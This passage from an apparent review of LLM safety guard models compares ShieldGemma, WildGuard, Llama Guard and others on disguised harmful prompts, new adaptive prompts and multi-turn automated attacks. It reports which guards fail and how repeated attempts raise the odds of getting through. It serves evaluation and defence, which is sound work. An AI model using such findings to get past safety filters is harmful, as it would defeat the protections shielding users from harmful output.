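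None of these comparisons includes ShieldGemma. Google released it after the WildGuard paper, Liu and colleagues left it out, and Wang and colleagues list it in their survey but didn't test it. Kang and colleagues ran it only on Poly-Guard's plain items. Adding it to their attack test would have been hard, because that test keeps only items that every guard caught in plain form. ShieldGemma 2B caught nothing in finance, law or the two sets of European rules, so no items would have remained in those areas.

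The direct evidence comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), which tested ten guards on 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts. Of the harmful prompts, 700 came from two public collections of disguised requests. Young, a researcher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, had no guard of his own in the ranking.

| Guard | Harmful prompts caught |
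|---|---|
| WildGuard | 78.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 44.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 32.2% |
| Llama Guard models | 4.5–21.8% |

ShieldGemma is still well behind WildGuard, but it beats Llama Guard, which was ahead of it on GuardBench. The Llama Guards were extremely permissive on this test, passing 97% to 99% of the harmless prompts. Some of the collected prompts may be mainly attempts to get around safety rules, with little harmful content of their own. Llama Guard's policy lists kinds of harm but not attempts at evasion, so it could pass such prompts while following its instructions.

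Other tests don't show that ShieldGemma generally outperforms Llama Guard. On TRACE's prompts, which also include many disguised requests, ShieldGemma 9B scored below Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama Guard 4. On WildGuardTest's plain and disguised prompts together, it trailed Llama Guard 3 by 18 points. ShieldGemma still ranks below WildGuard on disguised prompts, but whether it beats Llama Guard depends on the test.

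### Opponents who adapt

A fixed set of disguised prompts tests a guard only on known disguises, and developers can train on published sets or similar prompts. Young therefore wrote 145 new prompts, many of which framed a harmful request as business or research. Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the 1,300 public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of the new ones.

That 57-point gap arises partly because 500 of the public prompts are harmless and only 10 of the new ones are. But the counts still imply that Qwen3Guard caught at least 85% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones. Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have seen the public prompts in training. The new prompts could also be harder, and the test can't separate the two explanations. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points.

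Wang and colleagues tested three automated attacks that adjust their requests as they go. Checking prompts with WildGuard cut the success rates of two of them from 49% to 0% and from 13% to 3%. The third, which worked over several messages, succeeded 91% of the time without a guard, 96% with WildGuard checking prompts and 95% with it checking replies. The small increase over no guard is probably chance, since each figure rests on 100 harmful requests, but WildGuard clearly gave no protection against this attack, which an average over fixed prompts would not have shown.

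An attacker can also keep trying. With WildGuard as a filter, the Tulu-2 chatbot answered 2.4% of the disguised harmful prompts. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have a 22% chance of at least one answer after 10 attempts and a 70% chance after 50. Real attempts aren't independent, so the chances could be lower if the guard detects the subject and blocks every version of a request, or higher if the attacker learns from each refusal.
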